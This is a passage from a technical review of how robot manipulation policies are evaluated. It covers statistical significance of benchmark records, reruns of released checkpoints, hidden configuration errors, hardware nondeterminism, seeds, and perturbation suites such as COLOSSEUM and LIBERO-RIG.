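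The upper threshold depends on the old score. Suppose the old score is 97%, or 15 failures in 500 episodes. The least favorable case is when the two policies never fail in the same episode, and by the formulas a significant improvement then requires a gain of eight episodes, or 1.6 points. A new score of 97.2% or 97.4% can't be a significant improvement, one from 97.6% to 98.4% might be, and one of 98.6% or more must be.

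The Wald test is an approximation for large samples, and its thresholds here are a little too low. If two equally good policies have different outcomes in three episodes, the new one succeeds in all three with a probability of one in eight, well above 5%. An exact test would raise the thresholds from three and eight episodes to five and nine.

The highest LIBERO scores leave almost no room for a statistically significant improvement. On LIBERO-Spatial, a perfect policy would succeed in only one more episode than the best published result, and the lower threshold for significance is three.

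Jiang and colleagues applied the thresholds to published claims of a new record on four benchmarks and counted the claims that must be significant:

| Benchmark | Provably significant records |
|---|---|
| LIBERO | 19.8% |
| SimplerEnv | 19.7% |
| RoboCasa | 53.3% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 73.7% |

Some of the other 80% of LIBERO records may still be true. Some are inconclusive, and the episode results might confirm them. Others have gaps too small to be significant, but those gaps may still be real. A larger share of records pass on RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0, partly because fewer papers report results on them, which leaves larger gaps between scores. Some papers also test policies on separately drawn starting states. The thresholds are stricter than necessary for that case, so a few more of these papers' records might pass a test designed for it.

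The shares may be too favorable. The study compares each new score with the previous best that the new paper reports, which may be lower than the best score available. The statistical test also can't correct for choosing a checkpoint by its test score. In the team's experiment on LIBERO-Long, that choice added 22 successes in 500 episodes, enough to pass the upper threshold, although both checkpoints came from training the same policy. The checkpoints may really differ, but a significant gap between them doesn't show that one training method is better than another.

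### Why episode results reveal smaller differences

Pairing helps because some starting states are hard for every policy, as they were for the two shirt-folding policies that Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared. This variation between starting states adds noise to both success rates in an unpaired comparison, but pairing cancels it and leaves only the starting states where one policy succeeds and the other fails. If the policies' outcomes were unrelated, pairing would bring almost no benefit.

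Arkhangelskiy gives a formula for the number of pairs needed to detect a gap Δ when the policies disagree in a share p<sub>d</sub> of episodes:

$$N\approx\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_d}+0.84\sqrt{p_d-\Delta^2}\right)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The constants correspond to a two-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting the gap. For a 5-point gap, the formula gives about 310 pairs if the policies disagree in 10% of episodes and about 780 if they disagree in 25%. Arkhangelskiy states 600 and 1,500, roughly twice as many. Without pairing, detecting the difference between 70% and 75% takes about 1,250 episodes per policy, so pairing can cut the number of episodes to about a quarter if the policies disagree in only 10% of them.

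Pairing episodes by initial state matters most when success rates are high. Suppose one policy succeeds in 485 of 500 episodes and another in 490. Treated as two independent samples, these results are far from significant. If the episode records show that the second policy succeeded from five initial states where the first failed, and the reverse never happened, the improvement is significant in an exact one-sided test. If the second succeeded from 15 states where the first failed, but failed from 10 where the first succeeded, there is little evidence that it is better.

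The same method works for losses under perturbation. For each starting state, an experimenter can subtract B's change in outcome from A's and measure how much the difference varies across states. This replaces four separate error terms with one. A state that becomes too hard for both policies in dim light contributes nothing to the difference, whereas in four unrelated samples it would add noise.

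Episode records also let readers account for differences between tasks, which they can't do with an overall percentage. *RoboHarness-RL* (2026) compares a robot-controlling model before and after reinforcement learning on identical starting states. In one set of scenes, the model improved on 19 tasks and got worse on nine. Episodes of the same task tend to have similar outcomes, so the study calculates the uncertainty of the average gain by repeatedly resampling whole tasks instead of single episodes.

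Jiang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks with fixed test sets require the outcome of every episode to be reported. For the standard LIBERO protocol, this would be a list of 2,000 successes and failures, each labeled with its task and starting state. Researchers could then compare a new policy with an old one without running the old one again.

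## Reruns of the same policy: undocumented settings, seeds and hardware

The software around a policy and the computer it runs on can move its success rate by several points, just as chance can. To find out how much they matter, researchers rerun another group's released checkpoint on the same benchmark and compare the result with the published score.

### Published scores and reruns

*vla-eval* reports eleven such reruns, covering six policies and three benchmarks. The table shows each rerun's score beside the published one. Scores on LIBERO and SimplerEnv are success rates, while a CALVIN score is the average number of tasks the policy completes in a chain of five.

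| Benchmark | Policy | Published | Rerun | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | OpenVLA | 76.5% | 76.2% | −0.3 |
| LIBERO | π0.5 | 96.9% | 97.7% | +0.8 |
| LIBERO | OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 96.7% | −0.4 |
| LIBERO | GR00T N1.6 | 97.0% | 94.9% | −2.1 |
| LIBERO | DB-CogACT | 94.9% | 94.7% | −0.2 |
| LIBERO | X-VLA | 98.1% | 97.4% | −0.7 |
| CALVIN | DB-CogACT | 4.06 | 4.02 | −0.04 |
| CALVIN | X-VLA | 4.43 | 4.30 | −0.13 |
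| SimplerEnv | GR00T N1.6 | 67.7% | 59.7% | −8.0 |
| SimplerEnv | DB-CogACT | 69.5% | 63.5% | −6.0 |
| SimplerEnv | X-VLA | 95.8% | 94.8% | −1.0 |

On LIBERO, five of the six scores came within a point of the published ones. Each rerun used the standard 2,000 episodes, and with that many, two runs of the same policy can differ by chance by about 1 point near a success rate of 97%, and by about 2.6 points near 76%. The score for GR00T N1.6 differed from the published one by more than chance would explain, but its rerun used a checkpoint from the user community, which may not be the one that produced the published score.

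The gaps of 6 and 8 points on SimplerEnv may not reflect real differences. DB-CogACT's test has only 96 episodes, so two runs could differ by 13 points by chance. X-VLA's one-point gap amounts to a single episode. GR00T's gap is harder to judge because it comes from a different simulated robot, and *vla-eval* gives episode counts only for the robot that the other two policies used. Most policies need further training for each benchmark, and the table omits pairs of policy and benchmark that have no public checkpoint.

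Reruns can also disagree with each other. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) ran π0.5 through LIBERO three times and averaged 96.5%, against 97.7% in the table. If both groups used the same released weights, that gap is larger than the 0.8 points or so that chance should produce. X-VLA's published CALVIN score is 4.43, but Jiang and colleagues got 4.17 when they reran it. Chance would explain a gap of only about 0.15, even if results varied as much as possible from one chain of tasks to the next. Most of these published scores repeat well, but a few differences need an explanation other than chance.

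### Settings that papers leave out

The close agreement in the table came only after a lot of debugging. *vla-eval* describes several settings that can ruin a score without raising an error.

X-VLA takes a reading of the arm's state as input, along with camera images. A simulator can often supply this reading from more than one source, such as the position the arm has reached or the position its controller is aiming for, and the numbers look alike. Using the wrong source cut X-VLA's success rate on LIBERO from 97.8% to 42%.

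Another error is misinterpreting the policy's output. An absolute action specifies a position for the gripper to reach, such as 40 cm in front of the base, while a relative action specifies how far to move it, such as 1 cm forward. Both consist of seven numbers, so software can't tell them apart by their format. If it treats an absolute action as a relative one, it commands the arm to move another 40 cm at every step, so the arm keeps moving past its target and the success rate is 0%.

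The most subtle error involved two correct descriptions of the same rotation. Simulators often store a rotation by an angle θ around an axis **n** as a quaternion, which has four numbers:

$$q=\left(\cos\tfrac{\theta}{2},\ \mathbf{n}\sin\tfrac{\theta}{2}\right)$$

The quaternions q and −q describe the same rotation, just as turning 200° one way leaves an object facing the same direction as turning 160° the other way. OpenVLA-OFT converts the quaternion to a shorter form, the axis multiplied by the angle in radians. Its code leaves the sign of q alone, so angles run from 0 to 2π. The first version of the *vla-eval* software flipped the sign whenever the first number in q was negative, which kept angles between 0 and π. For a 200° turn around the vertical axis, the original code gives (0, 0, 3.49), while *vla-eval* gave (0, 0, −2.79). The policy had learned only from values in the original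 format, so its success rate fell from 97% to 83% on LIBERO-Goal and from 95% to 56% on LIBERO-Long.

OpenVLA's test code crops each camera image to its central part, at a scale of 0.9, but the OpenVLA paper doesn't mention this. Without the crop, objects look slightly smaller than they did in training, and the policy's score drops by about 3 points. On SimplerEnv, GR00T needs the position and orientation of the gripper, which an internal, modified copy of the simulator provides but the official one doesn't. Without that input GR00T scores 0%. The 59.7% in the table is its score after *vla-eval* rebuilt the missing part.

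Time limits can also differ. Jiang and colleagues held four policies to SimplerEnv's standard limit of 60 steps on the block-stacking task, and some scored lower than their published results. They explain that several of the published scores come from longer limits, which give a policy more time to recover from a failed grasp. In their tests, X-VLA stacked the blocks in 59.7% of episodes. Its published total of 92 successes in 96 episodes over four tasks implies that it stacked them in at least 20 of 24 attempts, or 83%.

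When the published score is about 98%, a loss of 3 points is easy to miss, unlike a score of 0% or 42%, and it could easily decide a comparison if it affects only the baseline. One-off robustness studies are especially vulnerable to unnoticed errors because no published scores exist for perturbations that a group invented itself. Checking the nominal score against the published one catches only the worst mistakes. If a wrong setting does little harm in normal light but a lot in dim light, the policy will look fragile.

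### One interface for each policy and each benchmark

*vla-eval* offers an evaluation harness as the remedy. A harness is software that connects a policy to a benchmark, runs the episodes and records the results. Without one, installing everything on the same computer can be impossible because the required software versions conflict. The LIBERO benchmark needs version 3.8 of the Python programming language, and the ManiSkill2 benchmark needs version 3.10. CogACT requires version 4.40.1 of the transformers library, while X-VLA requires 4.44 or later.

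The harness therefore runs each benchmark in its own container, a package that contains a program and the exact software and files it needs, and runs each policy in a separate environment with its own libraries. The benchmark sends camera images and the instruction to the policy, the policy sends back actions, and the benchmark moves the simulation forward.

To add a policy, a developer writes one function that takes an observation and returns actions, usually in about 50 lines. To add a benchmark, a developer writes four functions, which reset the scene, advance it, prepare the observation and report the result. Two configuration files, one for the policy and one for the benchmark, list the settings for a run. The harness saves its own version number, the benchmark's configuration and the result of every episode.

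This arrangement connects N policies to M benchmarks with N+M pieces of software, instead of the N×M needed to connect every pair separately. For the harness's six policies and 14 benchmarks, that means 20 pieces instead of 84. Adding a seventh policy takes one new piece instead of 14.

The formula overstates how much work is saved in practice. Even with a common message format, someone still has to find out which rotation convention a policy learned and whether a benchmark expects absolute or relative actions. The developers found their errors by comparing intermediate values with those from each policy's original code. They have checked several policies this way on only three of the 14 benchmarks. But once someone finds the right setting, it stays in a public file, so the next group doesn't have to rediscover it.

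The harness also makes reruns faster. Benchmarks usually run one scene at a time while the policy sits idle, so simulation had been the bottleneck. By running 50 copies of LIBERO at once and processing policy requests in batches of 16, the harness completes 2,000 episodes in about 18 minutes instead of 14 hours.

### Records that don't match the run

A configuration file describes the intended run, which may differ from the actual one. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, discovered this while studying how VLAs respond to reworded instructions. They compared several controllers, meaning different ways of querying the same policy. The simplest, called canonical, gives the policy the instruction used in its training. Others query the policy with several rewordings and choose among the resulting actions.

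Li and colleagues' test harness selected a controller by matching the beginning of its name. One of the more elaborate controllers was called "canonical-unless-outlier", which begins with the name of the plain "canonical" controller, so the harness ran the plain one and saved the results under the longer name. Nothing crashed, and the numbers looked reasonable because they were valid results for the plain controller. Li and colleagues found the error in an audit, relabeled the results and ran the intended controller. Their harness now records which controller the program created, and an automatic test checks the selection.

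The mistake usefully produced a second run of the baseline. Although nothing had changed between the two runs, their results differed by 0.8 points for OpenVLA-OFT and by 2.0 points for the original OpenVLA.

The same team had a worse problem with a library. In their first test on LIBERO-Spatial, the original OpenVLA succeeded in 30.0% of 20 episodes, against a published rate of 84.7%. There was no warning, and the robot's movements looked plausible. The team ruled out three explanations before comparing the installed files and finding that they were using the modified copy of the transformers library that OpenVLA-OFT requires. This copy has the same version number as the official release, 4.40.1, and differs from it only in one short passage of one file.

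That passage controls which parts of the input the network can use at each position. Normally, each position can use only earlier ones, a rule called causal masking. The modified library removes this rule because OpenVLA-OFT produces a whole chunk of actions at once, and the parts of the chunk need information from each other. The original OpenVLA produces an action as seven numbers in sequence, choosing each number from 256 values and feeding it back in before choosing the next. Given the same images and instructions, it chose different values for three of the seven numbers without causal masking than with it. Its success rate rose to 85.6% with the official library.

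Separate environments of the kind *vla-eval* uses would probably have prevented this, because the two policies would not have shared a library. But a list of version numbers would not have revealed the problem, and a container with the wrong library inside would have reproduced the same 30%. Li and colleagues' software now tests the behavior directly. Before each run, it builds a tiny network, changes the later part of its input, and stops if the result at the first position changes.

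### How a different processor changes an episode

Even with the right settings and software, the same test can turn out differently on another computer. Jiang and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT on one LIBERO-Goal task on two computers with the same model of graphics processor (GPU). The main processor (CPU) was an AMD chip in one and an Intel chip in the other. The checkpoint, seed, starting state and code were identical. They recorded the simulator state, images, actions and outcome at every step:

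1. At step 0, the simulator states already differed by a tiny amount.
2. At step 54, the difference first appeared in the camera images.
3. At step 58, the policy's actions differed.
4. At step 88, the success checker gave different answers in the two runs.

The first difference comes from rounding. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of the calculations can affect the last digit. In standard double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 is 0.6000000000000001 if the computer adds the first two numbers first, and 0.6 if it adds the last two first. Different processors can do the same program's arithmetic slightly differently.

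The images presumably stayed identical for so long because each colour in a pixel has only 256 possible levels, so a tiny shift in an object's position rarely changes any of them. The difference then grew as the gripper grasped and lifted a bowl, because the simulator handled the contact between bowl and table differently in the two runs.

The four-step delay between images and actions is consistent with how often this policy receives new images. In the standard test script, which Li and colleagues also used, the robot waits ten steps and then executes eight actions for each new set of images. The policy therefore receives images at steps 10, 18, 26 and so on, and the first set after step 54 arrives at step 58. From then on the two robots moved differently, which in turn affected the images that followed.

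Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on four combinations of benchmark and policy, changing either the CPU or the GPU:

| Benchmark and policy | Different CPU | Different GPU |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, OpenVLA-OFT | States differed in all 10 tasks, images and actions in 5 | Actions differed from step 10 |
| CALVIN, GR-1 | No difference in 50 sequences | Actions differed from step 0 |
| SimplerEnv, CogACT | Actions and states differed from step 0, outcome at step 38 | Actions and states differed from step 0, but both runs failed |
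| RoboCasa, StarVLA | States differed at once, images and actions from step 4, outcome at step 19 | Actions and states differed from the first steps, outcome at step 18 |

Repeated runs on the same computer matched exactly, so these differences come from the hardware. The CALVIN result shows that different CPUs can produce an exact match, though it can't be relied on. These traces cover a few episodes, chosen to find out whether and how runs diverge. They don't show how much a success rate changes, because a new failure in one episode may cancel out a new success in another.

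### Four targets for a rerun

Jiang and colleagues use these results to choose among their four targets for a rerun: bitwise identity, the same outcome in every episode, the same overall score, and statistical agreement.

Bitwise identity is useful for debugging on a single computer, because any mismatch then points to a change in the software. It is too strict for checking somebody else's result, since seven of the eight hardware comparisons in the table would fail it.

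Reproducing the outcome of every episode is difficult. Li and colleagues ran one configuration of OpenVLA-OFT twice from the same 500 starting states, and the outcomes differed in 20 episodes (4%). They attribute this to low-precision arithmetic on a busy GPU. If each of those episodes is equally likely to switch from failure to success or from success to failure, the net change between two such runs has a standard deviation of about 4.5 episodes, or 0.9 percentage points of success rate. If a new policy succeeds in four more episodes out of 500 than an old one, rerunning the old policy could therefore produce as large a gain.

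Two runs can reach the same overall score by luck. Statistical agreement is a better target, but it is weak evidence when the sample is small. DB-CogACT's rerun on SimplerEnv agrees statistically with the published score despite a 6-point gap, because 96 episodes are too few to distinguish a gap that size from chance. A rerun with a wrong setting could also agree statistically if it had few enough episodes. Jiang and colleagues therefore want researchers to release more material, including commands, configurations, checkpoints, seeds, starting states, software versions, processor models and the outcome of every episode.

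Wang and colleagues apply a similar idea by grading each rerun. Of the six policies they tested, they label three protocol-faithful, one a near-reproduction and two pending verification. Only the protocol-faithful three count in their strict comparisons. This excludes the policy with their highest LIBERO score, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 at 98.1%, because the public evidence for how it ran is still incomplete.

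### When hardware differences reach the score

Many newer simulators run the physics on a GPU, which can simulate thousands of scenes at once. In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven of these simulators produce the same result each time they run the same scene. In the test scene, a steel ball rolls down a slope into a stack of 27 small wooden cubes. They ran 16 identical copies of the scene in parallel and repeated the run ten times, with fixed seeds and no deliberate randomness.

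To compare two results, they paired each cube in one with a cube in the other so that the average distance between paired cubes was as small as possible. The table gives this average, first between copies within a run and then between whole runs.

| Simulator | Between copies | Between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| MJX | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Isaac Lab | 4.21 cm | 0 cm |
| ManiSkill | 4.76 cm | 0 cm |
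| MuJoCo Playground | 0 cm | 1.39 cm |
| MuJoCo Warp | 4.55 cm | 2.15 cm |
| Madrona | 32.53 cm | 11.47 cm |

The cubes are 2 cm wide, so a 4 cm difference is large. Zhang and colleagues suggest that copies differ because a GPU splits its additions among many small processors, which can finish in a different order for each copy. Runs may differ when a tiny rounding error changes the sequence of calculations the simulator uses to resolve a collision. Madrona's figures are high partly because its cubes had too little friction and slid far across the table.

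The Isaac Lab and ManiSkill results are the most troublesome for robustness tests. Identical starting states lead to different outcomes in different copies, yet repeating the whole run gives the same answer, which makes the simulators look perfectly reproducible. If the same happens with a robot in the scene, a laboratory that runs 50 copies at once may get different episode results from one that runs ten, even with the same file of starting states. Repeatable results also aren't necessarily accurate. ManiSkill came closest to a physical version of the experiment, with an average error of 2.5 cm, while Genesis was perfectly repeatable but had an error of 4.8 cm.

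This test used one computer and a scene designed to magnify small differences, and it included no policy or camera images. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on policies' success rates. Their benchmark contains 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. They ran three policies on three RTX 4090 graphics cards, using one fixed layout per task and three seeds on each card. The standard deviation between cards was at most 1.1 percentage points in any of the five groups of tasks, and at most 0.5 points for the overall success rate.

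That is reassuring, but the test was easy. All three cards were the same model, whereas Jiang and colleagues compared different models of card. The policies also fail at most of these tasks, which leaves little room for their scores to vary. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 averages 4.2% on the full benchmark, so a standard deviation of 0.5 points is about an eighth of its score.

Wang and colleagues reran six LIBERO policies that nearly always succeed. They ran each checkpoint through all 2,000 episodes three times, and the standard deviation of its average success rate was between 0.06 and 0.65 percentage points. Chance alone would give about 0.4 points at a success rate of 97%, so it seems to explain the variation. However, the six policies' averages differ by only 1.58 points, and Wang and colleagues decline to rank the closest ones.

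Hardware and run-to-run differences therefore matter when two success rates differ by about one percentage point, as those of leading policies on LIBERO often do. They matter much less when a perturbation lowers a policy's success rate by 20 points. They are also a problem for anyone studying single episodes, for example to find out why a policy failed under a particular lighting condition, because the failure may not recur on another computer.

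### Evaluation seeds and training seeds

A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator. Papers use the word for both evaluation seeds, which control randomness during testing, and training seeds, which control randomness while the policy learns. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the evaluation seed affects how the simulator resets and the order of the tasks, while the policy's weights stay the same. A training seed affects things such as the policy's initial weights and the order in which it sees the examples, so changing it produces a new checkpoint.

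A small spread over three evaluation seeds shows only that one checkpoint performs consistently. If each new training run shifts the true success rate p with a standard deviation of σ, and a group trains K policies and tests each in n episodes, the standard error of the average is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\frac{p(1-p)}{Kn}}$$

Suppose the mean success rate p is 90%, and the true success rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation σ of 3 points. Testing one policy for 500 episodes gives a standard error of 3.3 points. Testing it for 5,000 episodes reduces the error only to 3.0 points, but training three policies and testing each for 500 episodes reduces it to 1.9.

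*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) measured both kinds of variation on a small physical robot arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. The task was to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on between 12 and 200 demonstrations, repeated the training with different seeds, and tested the policies in blocks of ten episodes, always with the same ten arrangements of the balls. Policies trained on the same number of demonstrations all used the same ones, so a new training seed changed only the randomness of training.

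When Cowling tested the same checkpoint in two blocks of ten episodes, the blocks differed by two successes on average. One checkpoint of π0.5, for example, succeeded six times in its first block and eight in its second. Two sets of ten coin tosses differ by about 1.8 heads on average, so keeping the balls in fixed positions did little to make the results repeatable.

Training seeds can have a much larger effect. Diffusion Policy, a method that builds each movement by gradually removing noise from a random one, was trained twice with 100 demonstrations. One checkpoint failed in all 20 of its episodes, while the other succeeded in 6 of 10. If the two were equally good, all six successes would come from the second checkpoint less than once in a thousand times.

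Cowling has a simple way to check whether blocks vary by more than chance. It compares the spread of their results with the spread expected from coin tosses at the same average rate, so a ratio of 1 means that chance is enough to explain it. The three Diffusion Policy blocks had zero, zero and six successes, where two each would be average, and the ratio is

$$\frac{1}{3-1}\cdot\frac{(0-2)^2+(0-2)^2+(6-2)^2}{10\times0.2\times0.8}=7.5$$

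A group that trained only one of these two policies would have reported a success rate of either 0% or 60% for the same method and demonstrations. This is an extreme case from a small sample, but most robustness studies test only one checkpoint per method, so they could not detect even a difference this large.

Papers often report "three seeds" without specifying whether these are training or evaluation seeds. Chen and colleagues trained most policies on their simulation leaderboard three times, so their standard deviations include differences between training runs. Wang and colleagues note that theirs don't. A shared suite can fix the evaluation seeds for everyone in a single file, if its code uses them correctly. Each additional training seed requires training the policy again, which for a large VLA can take far more compute than the test.

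## How a shared suite defines, applies and records a perturbation

A shared suite has to turn a phrase such as "the camera moves" into numbers that every laboratory applies the same way. Most suites do this by adding a layer of settings to existing tasks. The layer changes one property of the scene and leaves the instruction and the success checker unchanged.

### The parts of the interface

| Part | Example | Disagreement it prevents |
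|---|---|---|
| Base task | Close a box | Different objects and layouts |
| Named factor | Camera pose (position and angle) | A moved camera in one paper, a cropped image in another |
| Parameter range | Up to 0.1 along each axis | Mild changes in one paper, severe ones in another |
| Sampled value | 0.06 to the left in episode 7 | Easier draws for one policy than for its rival |
| Modified simulator | The suite's own code moves the camera | Different code for the same change |
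| Unchanged success checker | The lid has turned at least 60 degrees | Different definitions of success |

If laboratories North and South had used the same suite, they would have tested policy P over the same brightness range, and a reader could have compared P with both Q and R.

Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *THE COLOSSEUM*, present a suite of 14 factors and describe each change as a covariate shift. The policy's observations x differ between training and testing, but the right action y for a given observation stays the same:

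$$p(x_{\text{test}})\neq p(x_{\text{train}}),\qquad p(y_{\text{test}}\mid x_{\text{test}})=p(y_{\text{train}}\mid x_{\text{train}})$$

This describes a repainted table well and a heavier block less well, because the block looks the same but may need a firmer push.

A perturbation can also make an unchanged success checker harder to satisfy. In one COLOSSEUM task, the robot drags a block with a stick, and the episode succeeds if any part of the block is inside a target square. The suite can shrink the block to half its size, and the robot then has to bring the block's centre closer to the square.

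### One COLOSSEUM episode, from configuration to score

COLOSSEUM adds its factors to tasks from RLBench, an older set of simulated robot tasks. Colosseum's *Quickstart* guide shows the files for a task in which the robot closes a box. An episode with a moved camera goes through these steps:

1. Two files from RLBench define the task. One holds the scene and the other holds the conditions for success. COLOSSEUM's settings are in separate files.
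2. A configuration file lists the factors that apply to the task, all switched off at first. The camera entry names three cameras, gives a position range of −0.1 to 0.1 and an angle range of −0.05 to 0.05 on each of three axes, and sets the random seed to 42.
3. Another file lists numbered test sets. Number 14 switches on the camera factor and leaves the others off.
4. The software draws a value from each range, and the simulator moves the cameras by those amounts.
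5. The policy receives the new images and the instruction and controls the arm as usual.
6. The success checker reads the angle of the lid's hinge. The episode succeeds if the hinge has turned at least 60 degrees from where it started.

Each test set has 25 episodes, so each success adds 4 percentage points to the score. PerAct, one of the policies that Pumacay and colleagues tested, closed the box in 16 of the 25 episodes with moved cameras (64%). Its published score without perturbation is 65%, which is impossible with 25 episodes because it isn't a multiple of 4. A list of episode outcomes would resolve the discrepancy.

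The benchmark has 235 test sets, or 5,875 episodes. Pumacay and colleagues generated the test data once and used it for every policy, so all policies faced the same randomly drawn conditions. Anyone entering their leaderboard must also train on the same 100 unperturbed demonstrations per task. The humanoid walking test by Cha and colleagues did not fix the training data. The leaderboard ranks policies by their percentage change from the nominal condition, which is undefined for a task where a policy never succeeds in that condition.

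The settings vary by task. The basketball can shrink or grow by 25%, but the hockey stick by only 5%, because a larger change could make the task unworkable. Some tasks also omit certain factors, because opening a drawer involves no second object to recolour, and the simulator can't put a new texture on an object made of several parts, such as the dishwasher. An average over tasks for "object size" therefore covers changes of different sizes on a subset of the 20 tasks.

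The software can also change while the configuration stays the same. Colosseum's setup instructions specify an older version of RLBench because newer versions are incompatible.

### Earlier suites and how they count factors

COLOSSEUM extends a line of similar suites. KitchenShift (2021) had 7 factors and 3 tasks, with fewer than ten settings per factor. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced Factor World, which has 11 factors, 19 tasks and over 100 settings per factor. COLOSSEUM has 14 factors and 20 tasks, and it added friction and mass as factors.

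Factor World separates training values from test values. It splits its 162 texture images evenly between the two, and its 170 distractor objects into 100 for training and 70 for testing. A policy trained only on the training textures can't have seen a test texture. For each factor, Xie and colleagues draw 100 new values and report the nominal success rate minus the success rate under perturbation.

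The number of factors doesn't reliably show how much a suite covers. Six of COLOSSEUM's 14 factors come from counting colour, texture and size separately for the object the robot handles and the object that receives it. Factor World counts an object's starting position as a factor, while COLOSSEUM varies the position in every episode and doesn't count it. The front page of COLOSSEUM's documentation lists only 12 factors, leaving out friction and mass.

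### Disruptors in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the policy receives a reward at each step, such as points for running forward, and learns to collect as much as possible. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process, in which the next state of the world depends only on the current state and the action. Robust-Gymnasium, the benchmark by Gu and colleagues, adds disruptors to this loop. A disruptor is a function that alters a signal on its way between the policy and the world, or alters the world itself. At step t, the loop is

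$$\tilde s_t=D_s(s_t),\quad \tilde r_t=D_r(r_t),\quad a_t\sim\pi_t(\cdot\mid\tilde s_t),\quad \tilde a_t=D_a(a_t),\quad s_{t+1}\sim P_t(\cdot\mid s_t,\tilde a_t)$$

The world is in state s, but the policy π receives an altered state s̃ and an altered reward r̃. It outputs an action a, but the robot carries out an altered action ã. P gives the probability of each possible next state, and an environment disruptor can change P, for example by making the ground slippery. The objective is to maximise the expected total of the rewards the world produces, even if the policy receives altered ones. This corresponds to leaving the success checker unchanged, although an environment disruptor may also change the reward rule.

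Disruptors work in four modes:

- Random disturbance adds noise, for instance from a normal distribution, to the state, reward, action or environment.
- Adversarial disturbance picks the alteration that does the most harm within set limits, and it can also act on all of these.
- Internal dynamic shift changes the robot's own body, such as lengthening its torso from 0.3 to 0.5.
- External disturbance changes the workspace, for example by moving the table or adding a second arm that gets in the way.

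Users can also set a disruptor to act at every step, once per episode, at fixed intervals or at random moments. They can apply it during both training and testing, or only during testing.

Gu and colleagues ran existing algorithms on a sample of the benchmark's more than 60 tasks. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, random noise on the state or action quickly lowered the scores of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, especially when it had trained without noise. Algorithms designed for robustness also did worse under disturbance. OMPO, for example, scored much lower when gravity and wind changed than in a stable environment. But PCRPO, an algorithm that learns under safety limits, scored higher with some disturbance during training than with none.

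In another experiment, a large language model acted as the adversary. It received a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and returned a false state as the policy's input. This reduced PPO's performance more than uniform noise from the same range, and attacking every 100 steps reduced it more than attacking every 500. Such an attack is harder to reproduce than a noise distribution because the result depends on the language model used.

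Robust-Gymnasium gives researchers a common way to describe and build tests, but they still choose the task, mode, noise level and timing. Two papers could both use it and have none of these in common.

### RRLS and the worst case

*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) specifies more of the test by giving each of its six simulated control tasks default uncertainty sets, which are ranges for one, two or three physical properties. For a two-legged walker, the largest set varies friction from 0.1 to 4.0 (normally 0.7), torso mass from 0.1 to 5.0 (normally 3.53) and thigh mass from 0.1 to 6.0 (normally 3.93).

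In its standard test, RRLS runs the policy at every point of an evenly spaced grid over the ranges, instead of drawing values at random. With ten values for each of three properties, for example, the grid would have 1,000 points. The worst-case score is the policy's average total reward at its worst point, and the average-case score is the mean over all points.

Zouitine and colleagues trained five methods with ten seeds each. TD3, an ordinary learning algorithm, trains under normal conditions, and domain randomization trains on random values from the ranges. The other three train against an adversary. In M2TD3 the adversary picks the physical properties, in RARL it pushes the robot, and in NR-MDP it interferes with the robot's actions. The table gives averages over five tasks, scaled so that TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1.

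| Method | Worst case | Average case |
|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

M2TD3 has the best worst-case score and domain randomization has the best average score, so even with identical ranges, the ranking depends on which score is used. The differences are uncertain because both methods' worst-case scores typically vary by about 1 between seeds. The ranges may also favor M2TD3, since they come from the paper that introduced it.

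A worst-case score counts only the worst condition, so it avoids the problem of how to mix mild and severe ones. But the worst condition is often at the edge of a range, so the score depends heavily on where the range ends. An average score depends on how much of the range lies above or below the normal value. For example, the four-legged Ant robot has a normal torso mass of 0.33, and the test range runs from 0.1 to 3.0, so over 90% of an even grid tests a torso heavier than normal, up to nine times as heavy.

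### The eleven hardware axes of LIBERO-RIG

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) combines fixed severity levels with a record of every test episode. The benchmark keeps all 40 of the usual LIBERO tasks, with their instructions, objects, checkers and starting states, and alters only the robot's hardware and setup. It has 11 factors, called axes, each with five levels.

| Axis | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
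|---|---|---|---|
| Scene camera turned on its mount | 2° | 10° | 25° |
| Scene camera moved around the workspace, and nearer or farther | 5°, 1.05 times | 20°, 1.2 times | 50°, 1.6 times |
| Scene camera's field of view (normally 45°) | ±2° | ±8° | ±18° |
| Wrist camera turned and shifted | 1°, 2 mm | 4°, 10 mm | 15°, 30 mm |
| Movement commands rotated about the vertical | 2° | 10° | 25° |
| Movements too strong or too weak | ±5% | ±20% | ±50% |
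| Control rate (normally 20 Hz) | 25 Hz | 50 Hz | 100 Hz |
| Noise in the reported hand position and angle | 2 mm, 0.5° | 10 mm, 2° | 50 mm, 8° |
| Robot base moved and rotated | 1 cm, 2° | 5 cm, 10° | 15 cm, 25° |
| Table raised or lowered | ±1 cm | ±4 cm | ±10 cm |
| Gripper pads worn or oversized | ±5% | ±15% | ±25% |

Ten of the axes apply to all four LIBERO suites, and table height applies to only two, which makes 42 combinations of axis and suite. Each combination has five levels, for a total of 210 conditions. A policy attempts 500 episodes in each condition.

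Cui and colleagues define most changes by a formula. To turn the scene camera by a total of v degrees, the software tilts it up or down, turns it left or right and rolls it, each by v/√3. Small rotations about perpendicular axes combine roughly like the sides of a box, so the total is

$$\sqrt{3\left(\tfrac{v}{\sqrt3}\right)^2}=v$$

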